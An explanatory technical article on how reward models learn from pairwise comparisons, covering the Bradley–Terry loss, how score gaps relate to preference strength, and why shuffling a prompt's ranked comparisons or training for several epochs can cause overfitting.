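# Score Gaps and Overfitting in Reward Models Trained on Pairwise Comparisons

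## How does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. The qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, are hard to define in a formula, and human judges are too slow to grade every response produced during training, so the reward model grades responses in their place.

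Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then collect people's preferences between its responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The preferences usually come as comparisons, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a judge preferred. Training on comparisons has two known weaknesses. When many comparisons come from one prompt, they largely repeat each other, and the label doesn't show how much better the preferred response was.

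Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write a judgment comparing two responses instead of giving each a numerical score. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model and a scoring model on the same labeled data. The generative model ranked responses much better, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used it to train a policy. They attribute this to a mismatch between the model's comparisons and the training algorithms, which need a number for every response. A scoring model produces that number directly, and "reward model" without further description usually means a scoring model.

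### One prompt, from responses to scores

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until somebody looks. The first answer correctly names the principle as quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" but is otherwise identical. The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

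To make training data from such responses, a developer shows a labeler the prompt and two of the answers and asks which is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes some interfaces that allow a tie, some that ask for the strength of the preference on a scale, and some that ask for a ranking of four or more answers. In every case, the result is usually a set of three items: the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. A labeler who knows the physics would mark the first cat answer as preferred and the second as rejected.

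*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design for a reward model, which is a language model with a small linear layer added. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text at the last token (word fragment) into a single number, the score. The reward model processes each response separately, even in training, and only the training loss combines the two scores.

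Liu and colleagues report the scores that one public reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave the three cat answers: 4.48 for the correct one, 4.47 for its one-word variant and 4.66 for the longer wrong answer. The model scored right and wrong answers almost the same, and it scored the longest answer highest.

Developers can use the scores in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N candidate responses and the user receives the one with the highest score, which here would be the third answer. In rejection sampling, the developer keeps high-scoring responses for further training. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older of two common algorithms, the reward is typically the score minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The other, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples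 several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For the three cat answers this gives about −0.65, −0.76 and +1.41, so training would push the policy toward the long wrong answer and away from the correct one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The rule that connects scores to choices comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and one of its familiar uses is the ranking of sports teams. Every contestant has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

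P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Reward models give scores that may be negative, so the strength becomes an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then leaves

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 mapping to one half. The predicted probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in A's favor, and a difference of 3 means about 20 to 1.

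The formula is easy to interpret for games between players, but applying it to responses requires some assumptions, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. Each response must have a fixed true value, given its prompt. Each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses must follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is an older model by Louis Thurstone, which has a slightly different S-curve.

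Preference datasets also have far fewer comparisons per item than sports data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. There, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Reward models can learn from fewer comparisons because they compute each score from the text, so training on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses, including ones that no labeler has compared.

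Learning from comparisons this way doesn't require that human judgment actually work by adding up points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, seems right to treat the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, without claiming that human values are literally a single scale.

### From probability to loss

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. The probability of a whole dataset is a product of many terms, one per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. For a single comparison, what remains is the Bradley–Terry loss:

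loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The quantity in brackets is the score gap, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Since the sigmoid is 1 / (1 + e^−gap), the loss can also be written as log(1 + e^−gap), and both forms appear in the literature. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Score gap | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
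| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The loss depends on which response the labeler preferred, but not on how strongly. If a reward model gives both responses the same score, its loss is 0.693, the same as for random guessing. A gap of −3, which is a confident mistake, gives a loss of 3.05. For the cat answers, the gap between the correct response and its one-word variant is 0.01, and the loss is 0.688, only slightly better than guessing. The gap between the correct response and the longer wrong answer is −0.18, and the loss is 0.787.

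### Why the scores have no zero point

Adding 100 to every score a reward model gives leaves each score gap unchanged, since (r_A + 100) − (r_B + 100) = r_A − r_B. The probabilities and losses depend only on these gaps, so they don't change either. The data therefore can't determine the zero point of the scale, and a score of 4.48 is meaningless on its own. The gap of 0.18 between two answers to the same prompt is meaningful because it determines the predicted probability that one is preferred over the other.

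The constant added to the scores may differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore give no direct basis for ranking answers to different prompts.

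Developers may still fix a zero for convenience. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). GRPO makes this step unnecessary because it subtracts the group's mean score, which removes any constant shared by all the responses' scores.

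### Rankings, epochs and overfitting

Reading a prompt and its responses takes time, so a developer gets more comparisons from each labeler by asking for a ranking of several responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, one for every pair, and each response appears in K−1 of them. If a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, the comparisons are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons. Their roughly 33,000 training prompts would give about 198,000 comparisons with four responses each, or almost 1.2 million with nine.

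Training processes the comparisons in batches and updates the reward model's parameters once after each batch. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Each example in a batch can be either a single comparison or, as in InstructGPT, a prompt with all its comparisons.

Developers hold back some comparisons from training to test whether the reward model has learned anything general. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. A reward model overfits when it keeps improving on the training comparisons but gets worse on the held-out ones, because it is memorizing particular examples. The loss on held-out comparisons can reveal problems that accuracy misses, since a gap of −0.1 and a gap of −3 lower accuracy equally, but the gap of −3 adds more to the loss.

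A reward model can't reach perfect held-out accuracy when people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy. Accuracy around 70% on such data can therefore be close to the best possible, and a gain of one or two points matters more than it seems to.

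Most developers train reward models for only one epoch to limit overfitting. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, and eight of the eighteen leading models in their comparison had been trained on the data twice.

### Three benchmarks

Public benchmarks replace contested preferences with pairs in which one response is better for a reason people can check. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher on chat, reasoning and safety prompts, so guessing gets 50%. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most of them, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model detects subtle errors, like the wrong word in the cat answer, and whether length and formatting bias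 its scores.

Nearly all of these tests measure only which response scores highest. The exception is Ties, a small part of RewardBench 2 whose questions have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. There, Malik and colleagues also check that the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss to the policy itself, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the equation for the policy that would be best for a given reward function under the usual penalty for drift, and solve it for the reward. The reward of a response equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually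 the policy's starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt-dependent term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the score gap. A developer can therefore replace each score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β·log(π/π_ref) and train the policy directly on the comparisons, which raises its probability for the preferred response relative to that for the rejected one.

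### Two separate problems

Comparisons drawn from the same ranking are redundant. When a labeler ranks nine responses, the dataset lists that one connected set of judgments as 36 examples, and each response appears in eight of them. The comparisons also leave out preference strength. One labeler may find the correct cat answer vastly better than its one-word variant and another may find it slightly better, yet both produce the same prompt, preferred response and rejected response. This loses information that is useful for training a policy. Wang and colleagues want a reward to order responses correctly and also to make score differences proportional to differences in quality.

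Overlap among comparisons and missing preference strength can each occur without the other. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no overlap within prompts, but its labels still omit preference strength. If labelers rated the strength of all 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses, those comparisons would overlap just as much. Lambert's textbook covers the two problems in separate sections, with a separate change to the loss for each. Grouping a prompt's comparisons in one batch addresses the overlap but doesn't add preference strength to the labels.

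## Does the pairwise loss ignore how far apart two responses are?

The Bradley–Terry loss ignores how far apart the responses are in a single comparison, because it does not include preference strength. But training uses thousands of comparisons, and the gap between two responses' scores also predicts how often people would choose one over the other. A reward model that predicts those choices well has learned something about how far apart responses are, even though the labels don't record it.

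### What a single label leaves out

Some annotators record preference strength. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that include it. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair and marked whether the better response was significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, so the difference between the two ratings shows the strength of the preference. The plain loss uses neither, so it treats a pair rated 5 and 1 the same as a pair rated 4 and 3.

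*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares losses for slight and strong preferences, and at any given score gap the plain loss is the same for both. Equal losses at equal gaps also lead to equal corrections. Training moves the scores according to the slope of the loss. With g for the score gap, the loss is log(1 + e^−g), and its derivative is

d(loss)/dg = −e^−g / (1 + e^−g) = −1 / (1 + e^g) = −sigmoid(−g)

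The loss falls as the gap g grows. The strength of the push toward a larger gap is sigmoid(−g), which is also the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response being the better one. The push is 0.95 at a gap of −3, 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. It depends only on the model's current gap, so two pairs with the same gap get the same push even if labelers found one choice obvious and the other close to a coin toss.

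The size of the resulting update to the model's parameters still varies between such pairs. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the full gradient as this push multiplied by the gradient of the gap, which measures how sensitive the gap is to the parameters. That second factor tends to grow with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal gaps, the updates within each group were larger for pairs whose representations were further apart.

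This distance is a poor measure of how strongly one response should be preferred. A model may represent the correct cat answer and its one-word variant almost identically, so the update is weak even though the variant is false. Two equally good answers in different styles may be far apart. On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found the weakest average updates in the reasoning category, where one small error often decides which response is better. They weighted each pair's loss by the inverse of the representation distance and saw gains of more than 5% in that category.

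### Gaps with no upper limit

Suppose 95% of judges prefer the first response in one pair, and 60% prefer the first response in another. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the correct gaps are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. A developer who collects one label for each pair will more likely than not get "first response preferred" for both. The table shows the loss at several gaps, first for that single label and then averaged over many judges.

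| Score gap | Loss with one label | Average loss if 60% prefer the first | Average loss if 95% prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.509 | 0.673 | 0.530 |
| 2.94 | 0.052 | 1.228 | 0.199 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 2.402 | 0.302 |

With many judges, the loss is lowest at the correct gap. If the 60% pair has 100 labels and the gap is 0.41, 60 labels push the gap up with a strength of 0.4 each, and 40 push it down with a strength of 0.6 each. Both sides total 24, so the gap doesn't change. With only one label, there is no opposing push, so a larger gap in favor of the chosen response always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. This is equally true for the 95% pair and the 60% pair.

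*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons determine the gap between the first two options quite closely. For the first and third, the best-fitting gap is plus infinity if the first option wins their single comparison, which has probability 0.73, and minus infinity if the third wins. In the second case, a policy that simply maximizes the score picks the third option, whose true score is 0.

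Real training ends after a finite number of steps, usually one epoch, so the gaps stay finite. But if a model already orders its training pairs correctly, multiplying all its scores by the same number above 1 still lowers the loss. The overall size of the gaps therefore depends partly on the learning rate and how long the model trained.

### What repeated labels recover

The case against the claim starts from the two right-hand columns of the table. If enough people judge each pair, the loss has a minimum at a score gap that depends on how one-sided their choices are. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over unlimited data recovers the true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can produce them. Otherwise it finds the closest fit, giving more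 weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

The best fit can be far from people's actual choices. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, and all three pairs are equally common. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so every gap is 0 despite a clear majority in every pair.

Even with a perfect fit, the score gap reflects how much judges agree, which is not quite the same as how strongly they prefer a response. If 99% of judges prefer an answer because the other has a typo, the correct gap is 4.6, although each of them may consider the difference slight. The correct gap is 0 if judges have strong preferences but split evenly between the two answers. Sun and colleagues' assumptions for the Bradley–Terry model rule out this mismatch. They assume that people disagree only when personal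 biases outweigh a difference in true value, so larger differences always mean more agreement. The mismatch is fairly common in real data. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

Some evidence suggests that the score gaps of trained reward models do work as log-odds. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares score gaps with the share of pairs in which people chose the higher-scoring response. Models trained only on helpfulness data matched the sigmoid curve very well. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, as people agreed with them somewhat more often than the gaps implied. But the match isn't automatic. *How Humans Help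 LLMs* (2025) reports that adjusting the probabilities from public reward models for possible overconfidence brought the predictions closer to the observed choices.

A reward model can match the curve even if each training pair has only one label, because it can't set each gap separately. Suppose the more detailed answer won 70% of many similar comparisons. If the model can't distinguish the exceptions in advance, its loss is lowest when it gives all of these pairs a gap near ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The labels from different pairs then act like repeated labels for one pair. But the gaps match the curve only on average. Among pairs with a gap of 0.85, the correct gap may be 3 for some and 0 for others.

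Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score gaps reflect the strength of preference in individual pairs. They trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and examined 500 held-out examples from each. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favored response an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.66 when most of them called the pair a tie. Its gaps therefore contained some information about how strongly annotators preferred one response.

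But the score gaps didn't separate pairs that annotators agreed on from pairs they disputed. The researchers treated a small gap as a sign of dispute and measured how often a randomly drawn disputed pair had a smaller gap than a randomly drawn agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, known as AUROC, and the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label, which keeps the disagreement in the data, didn't help.

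This result suggests that a few more labels per pair would not be enough. The model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree about a new pair, and it apparently doesn't learn to do this from four labels on each training pair. The type of disagreement probably matters too. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt, where people want different answers, but the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a small difference in quality.

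### What single labels recover

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) discuss in an appendix to *ResponseRank* how ordinary training learns preference strength without any label for it. They concede that the loss alone may not be enough when every pair is unique and has one hard label, since the gaps could then grow forever. In that case, learning preference strength must also depend on the reward model using one scoring function, usually a smooth one, for all responses.

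A ranking shows how the single scoring function helps. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, and the model learns both orders, then

gap(A, C) = gap(A, B) + gap(B, C)

Both terms on the right are positive, so the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. If the two smaller gaps are 1 each, the model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) proves that two of the three probabilities determine the third in any model where the choice probability rises with the score difference.

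Ranking response A above B and B above C doesn't determine whether B is closer in quality to A or to C. Suppose A and B are both excellent and C is terrible. For any fixed gap between the scores of A and C, the total loss on the three comparisons is still lowest when B's score is halfway between them, because the loss is convex and treats the two smaller gaps alike. If only the ranking influenced the scores, the model would space the three responses evenly. Any better estimate of where B belongs has to come from other comparisons with similar responses.

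To measure how much distance a model learns, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation. Take two random items X and X′, with true values u and learned scores û. The measure is the ordinary correlation, over many such pairs, between the true distance and the learned distance:

PDC = Corr( |u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)| )

A result of 0 means the learned distances have no linear relation to the true ones, and 1 means a perfect match. Adding a constant to all scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the result. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a model can get a high result even if it ranks some pairs in the wrong order, so accuracy should be reported separately. The metric also requires the true values, which real preference datasets don't have.

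The researchers therefore used synthetic data. Each item had 20 random attributes, and a randomly generated neural network assigned its true value. They trained a smaller network on only 50 comparisons, tested it on 200 others, and repeated this 100 times. They generated the labels in three ways. In the deterministic version, the item with the higher value always won. In the stochastic version, choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the third version, choices came from drift-diffusion, a psychological model in which evidence builds up until a person decides. About 8% of the labels were wrong in each of the last two versions.

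| How the choices were made | PDC of the plain Bradley–Terry model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.53 | 77.7% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 76.3% |
| Stochastic | 0.53 | 76.9% |

All three correlations are clearly above zero. The deterministic result is the most informative because a narrow win and a huge win always produced the same label there. Those labels showed only which response was better, so the 0.53 must come from the shared scoring function and its smoothness. The stochastic labels also carried some information about how far apart the responses were, through occasional upsets, yet the correlation was no higher. With 50 comparisons, there were probably too few upsets to learn from.

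A correlation of 0.53 still leaves roughly 70% of the variation in distance unexplained. ResponseRank, which also uses simulated response times as a sign of preference strength, reached correlations of 0.56 to 0.68 on the same data. The setting also favors the plain model, since the true values came from a neural network similar to the one learning them, and human preferences may be less smooth. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the strength learned this way as indirect and potentially weak or noisy.

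### Order and distance

A reward model can get the order of responses right and the distances wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough for picking good responses. Suppose the true values of three responses are 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.73, the square roots. Best-of-N sampling picks the third response whether it uses the true values or the scores. The model would predict the wrong choice probabilities, but Sun and colleagues consider predicting those harder than what the task requires, and they propose training a simple classifier that isn't meant to predict them.

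Reinforcement learning is different because it maximizes an average score. A policy that gives the worst and the best of these responses half the time each has an average true value of 1.5, while a policy that always gives the middle one averages 1. By the square-root scores, the first averages 0.87 and the second still averages 1, so training would favor the second policy, which is worse by true value. A reward model that orders every pair correctly can therefore still lead to a worse policy when training has to trade one outcome against another.

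Sun and colleagues also show that a neural network's score gaps approach the true differences in reward, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward function. But their error bound gets worse as the choice probability approaches 0 or 1. Estimating a 60% probability as 61% changes the gap by 0.04, while estimating 95% as 96% changes it by 0.23. Strong preferences are thus the hardest to measure from choices alone, and Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in value.

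### How sampling changes the gap

So far the gap has depended on people's choices and on the model. It can also depend on how the developer picked the responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, the learned score is

score = log(frequency among preferred responses / frequency among rejected responses)

plus a constant for the prompt. A response that is four times as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones gets a score of 1.39, which is the natural logarithm of 4. If the developer draws the rejected responses from another source, the scores change, even if people's opinions stay the same.

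The same researchers applied this to a common recipe for making preference data. The developer samples N responses, takes the best as the preferred response and pairs it with a weaker one. In Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, the mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same language model. Let F be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than a given response, and F′ the same share for a second one. The learned gap between the two is then

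gap = N · log(F / F′) + a term that stays bounded as N grows

The order of the responses remains correct, but the gap grows roughly in proportion to N. Suppose one response is at least as good as 90% of the model's output and another is at least as good as 50%. If every response is rare, the bounded term is about −log(F / F′), so the gap is about (N − 1) · log(0.9/0.5). For these same two responses, the gap is 0.59 with N = 2, 1.76 with N = 4, and 8.8 with N = 16. Read as log-odds, a gap of 0.59 means that the better response wins about 64% of the time, and a gap of 8.8 means that it almost never loses.

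The formula also shows that these gaps depend more on how the two responses rank among the language model's outputs than on how much they differ in quality. F and F′ are close if the model rarely produces responses that fall between the two, so the gap can be small even between a harmful answer and a good one. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as something developers can use. On safety data, they made lower-scoring responses more common in the pool of candidates, which put more responses between the harmful and the acceptable ones, and the reward model's accuracy improved. Accuracy fell substantially when they made high-scoring responses more common.

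In practice, developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, either at random or by choosing the worst. If the judge never makes a mistake, as the theory assumes, the better response in each pair always wins. The best-fitting gap is then infinite unless something limits the model's scores, and more data doesn't help because the worse response still never wins. With such a limit, the gaps approach those of the simpler case as N grows.

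### A more precise version of the claim

The plain loss doesn't use ratings of preference strength. If two pairs have the same current score gap, it pushes the scores within each pair apart equally, however strongly people preferred one response. Training estimates the log-odds that one response beats another in the data the developer assembled. This estimate tracks preference strength to the extent that people disagree because responses are close in quality, and that the method of choosing pairs doesn't stretch the gaps. With one label per pair, it also depends on the model generalizing well from similar comparisons.

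## Why does shuffling comparisons from the same prompt cause overfitting?

OpenAI ran into this problem while training the reward model for InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that when they split these rankings into comparisons and shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The overfitting stopped when they kept each prompt's comparisons together as one batch element. The paper gives no accuracy or loss for the shuffled run, so it's hard to tell how bad the overfitting was.

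### Eight updates in one epoch

Ouyang and colleagues explain the overfitting in a footnote. Suppose a labeler ranks nine responses. Response A then appears in eight comparisons, one with each other response, and shuffling scatters these across the epoch. If all of the roughly 33,000 training prompts had nine responses and each batch held 64 comparisons, an epoch would have about 18,700 batches. The chance that at least two of A's comparisons landed in the same batch would be about 0.15%. Training would therefore almost always update the model on A's text eight separate times, or K−1 times for a ranking of K responses. The reward model already tended to overfit after one epoch, when texts start to repeat, so repeating them within an epoch also caused overfitting.

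Eight ordinary epochs repeat each comparison eight times with the same label, whereas a shuffled epoch shows each comparison once, so A faces a new rival every time. But A's earlier results still help predict its later ones. In a ranking with no ties, A beats one randomly chosen rival half the time and both of two randomly chosen rivals a third of the time. If A has won once, its chance of winning again is therefore (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. After m wins in a row the chance is (m+1)/(m+2), so a response that has beaten seven rivals beats the eighth with probability 8/9.

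When the same response appears in several comparisons, a reward model can lower its training loss by raising its score for any response that has already won, without learning what made it good. This doesn't help on held-out prompts, because their responses have no earlier results to memorize. If each response appeared in only one comparison, memorizing results wouldn't lower the training loss either.

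### How much of a ranking is repetition

The 36 labels from a ranking of nine look like 36 separate judgments. If they were, they could take 2^36 different forms, or about 69 billion. A ranking without ties allows only 9! = 362,880 of these, because the labels have to be consistent with a single order. Measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, the ranking carries at most

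log2(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits

| Responses ranked | Labels | Possible rankings | Information in the ranking | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 0.76 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 bits | 0.69 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 0.51 |

So if all rankings are equally likely, about half of the labels' capacity is redundant with nine responses, and about a quarter with four. If some responses are obviously bad, the ranking is partly predictable and carries less information. The best sorting method can recover any order of nine items with 19 well-chosen comparisons, and any order of four with 5.

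Labeling errors repeat as well. If a labeler ranks the worst of nine responses first because they overlooked a mistake in it, the dataset gains eight wrong labels that all favor that response. If the eight labels were independent and each were wrong a quarter of the time, all eight would be wrong only about once in 65,000 cases. Shuffling treats them as independent, so a single error looks like strong evidence for the worst response.

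### Prompts, responses and implied labels

Comparisons from one ranking depend on each other because they share a prompt, they share responses, and some labels follow from others by transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A developer could separate these three causes by choosing which pairs to keep, as in this example with four responses.

| Comparisons kept | Same prompt | Shared responses | Implied labels |
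|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | yes | no | no |
| A–B, B–C, C–D | yes | yes | no |
| All six | yes | yes | yes |

InstructGPT's shuffled data had all three kinds of dependence, so we can't tell which of them caused the overfitting. The footnote's explanation is the repeated use of responses, whereas Lambert attributes the correlation to the shared prompt.

A shared prompt alone gives the reward model little to memorize, because any amount the model adds to the scores of all the prompt's responses cancels in the score gap. The prompt must therefore contribute to overfitting indirectly. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and a single labeler's tastes shape the whole ranking. For example, the model might learn that bulleted answers win for that prompt when in fact one labeler liked bullets.

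Sun and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the shared prompt. They generated two responses for each training prompt and used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. Comparing responses to different prompts produced substantially better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar, for instance when the researchers used the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. This suggests that a label on two answers to the same prompt often carries less information than a label on answers to different prompts. The experiment didn't test whether repeated prompts cause overfitting, since each prompt supplied only one pair in the same-prompt condition.

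### Why reward models tolerate so little repetition

A comparison contains two long texts but gives at most one bit of feedback. The network has billions of parameters (six billion for InstructGPT), so in almost any pair of texts it can find some detail that matches the label. Much of the feedback is also noise. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a model that predicts their labels much more accurately than that is probably memorizing individual judgments. The loss on a single label also always falls as the score gap grows, so every pass pushes the scores further apart, even for pairs the model already orders correctly.

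Ouyang and colleagues found that reward model training was quite sensitive to the number of epochs. Training for several epochs quickly overfitted the model and clearly raised its validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. They trained the reward model for one epoch. The language models they fine-tuned on example answers also overfitted by validation loss after one epoch, but the researchers trained these for 16 epochs because people preferred the resulting answers. A rising validation loss therefore doesn't always mean a less useful model.

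Other developers also limit reward model training to one epoch. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports training reward models for one epoch, after earlier experiments showed that longer training could lead to overfitting. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes heavy memorization and a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere instead trained in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones.

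*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is more informative about the cause because its 72-billion-parameter reward model learned from only two responses per prompt, so there was no ranking to split up. One epoch still gave better results than longer schedules. This supports the second half of the footnote's argument, that repeated data is harmful, and shows that the harm can occur without any overlap within prompts. However, a second epoch repeats the prompt, both responses and the label together, so such results can't isolate any of the three sources.

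### When several epochs do no harm

The one-epoch rule has exceptions. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, reports training reward models for five epochs without a significant drop in evaluation accuracy. For the models they actually used, the researchers stopped training when accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

Malik and colleagues offer newer and broader evidence. They found that reward models trained for two epochs did well on their benchmark. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, and several of those that led to good policies had trained for more than one epoch. They concluded that extra epochs don't inherently hurt. Their training data included 270,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o and 80,000 selected from existing datasets. Labels from a single AI judge may be more consistent than those from a team of people, which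 would leave less noise to memorize, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

The studies probably disagree partly because InstructGPT's validation loss got worse with more epochs, while the two studies with milder results looked mainly at accuracy. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the scores in every pair differ by 0.85, whether or not the order is correct. The average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every gap, accuracy stays at 70%, but the loss rises to 0.84, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The findings can both be true if extra epochs widen the gaps without changing the order of many pairs.

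### Rare comparisons and iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues trace the overfitting to responses that appear in very few comparisons. They prove that the infinite score gap in their three-option example, where one pair has a single label, can arise at any dataset size above 500 comparisons. If the rare option is expected to appear once in the dataset, it has at least a 36% chance of appearing exactly once and, if it does, at least a 26% chance of beating the better option. A fully fitted model therefore has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons.

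Stopping training early reduces overfitting because it limits how far a score can move on little evidence. If all options start with equal scores, one step of training on the whole dataset moves each score in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. An option with one comparison therefore moves only a little, while one with hundreds more wins than losses moves much further. With continued training, the score of an option with one comparison can also move far.

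Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each label starts at 1 for the response the judge preferred. After every epoch, the algorithm replaces it with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · predicted probability

The language model experiments used β = 0.7. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label becomes 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72. The best-fitting score gap for this soft label is 0.94, whereas the original label of 1 had no finite best-fitting gap. When a pair has many comparisons, its scores move faster than its labels, and the predicted probabilities approach the observed frequencies. If there are only a few comparisons, the labels move toward one half before the scores have changed much, so the gap stays small.

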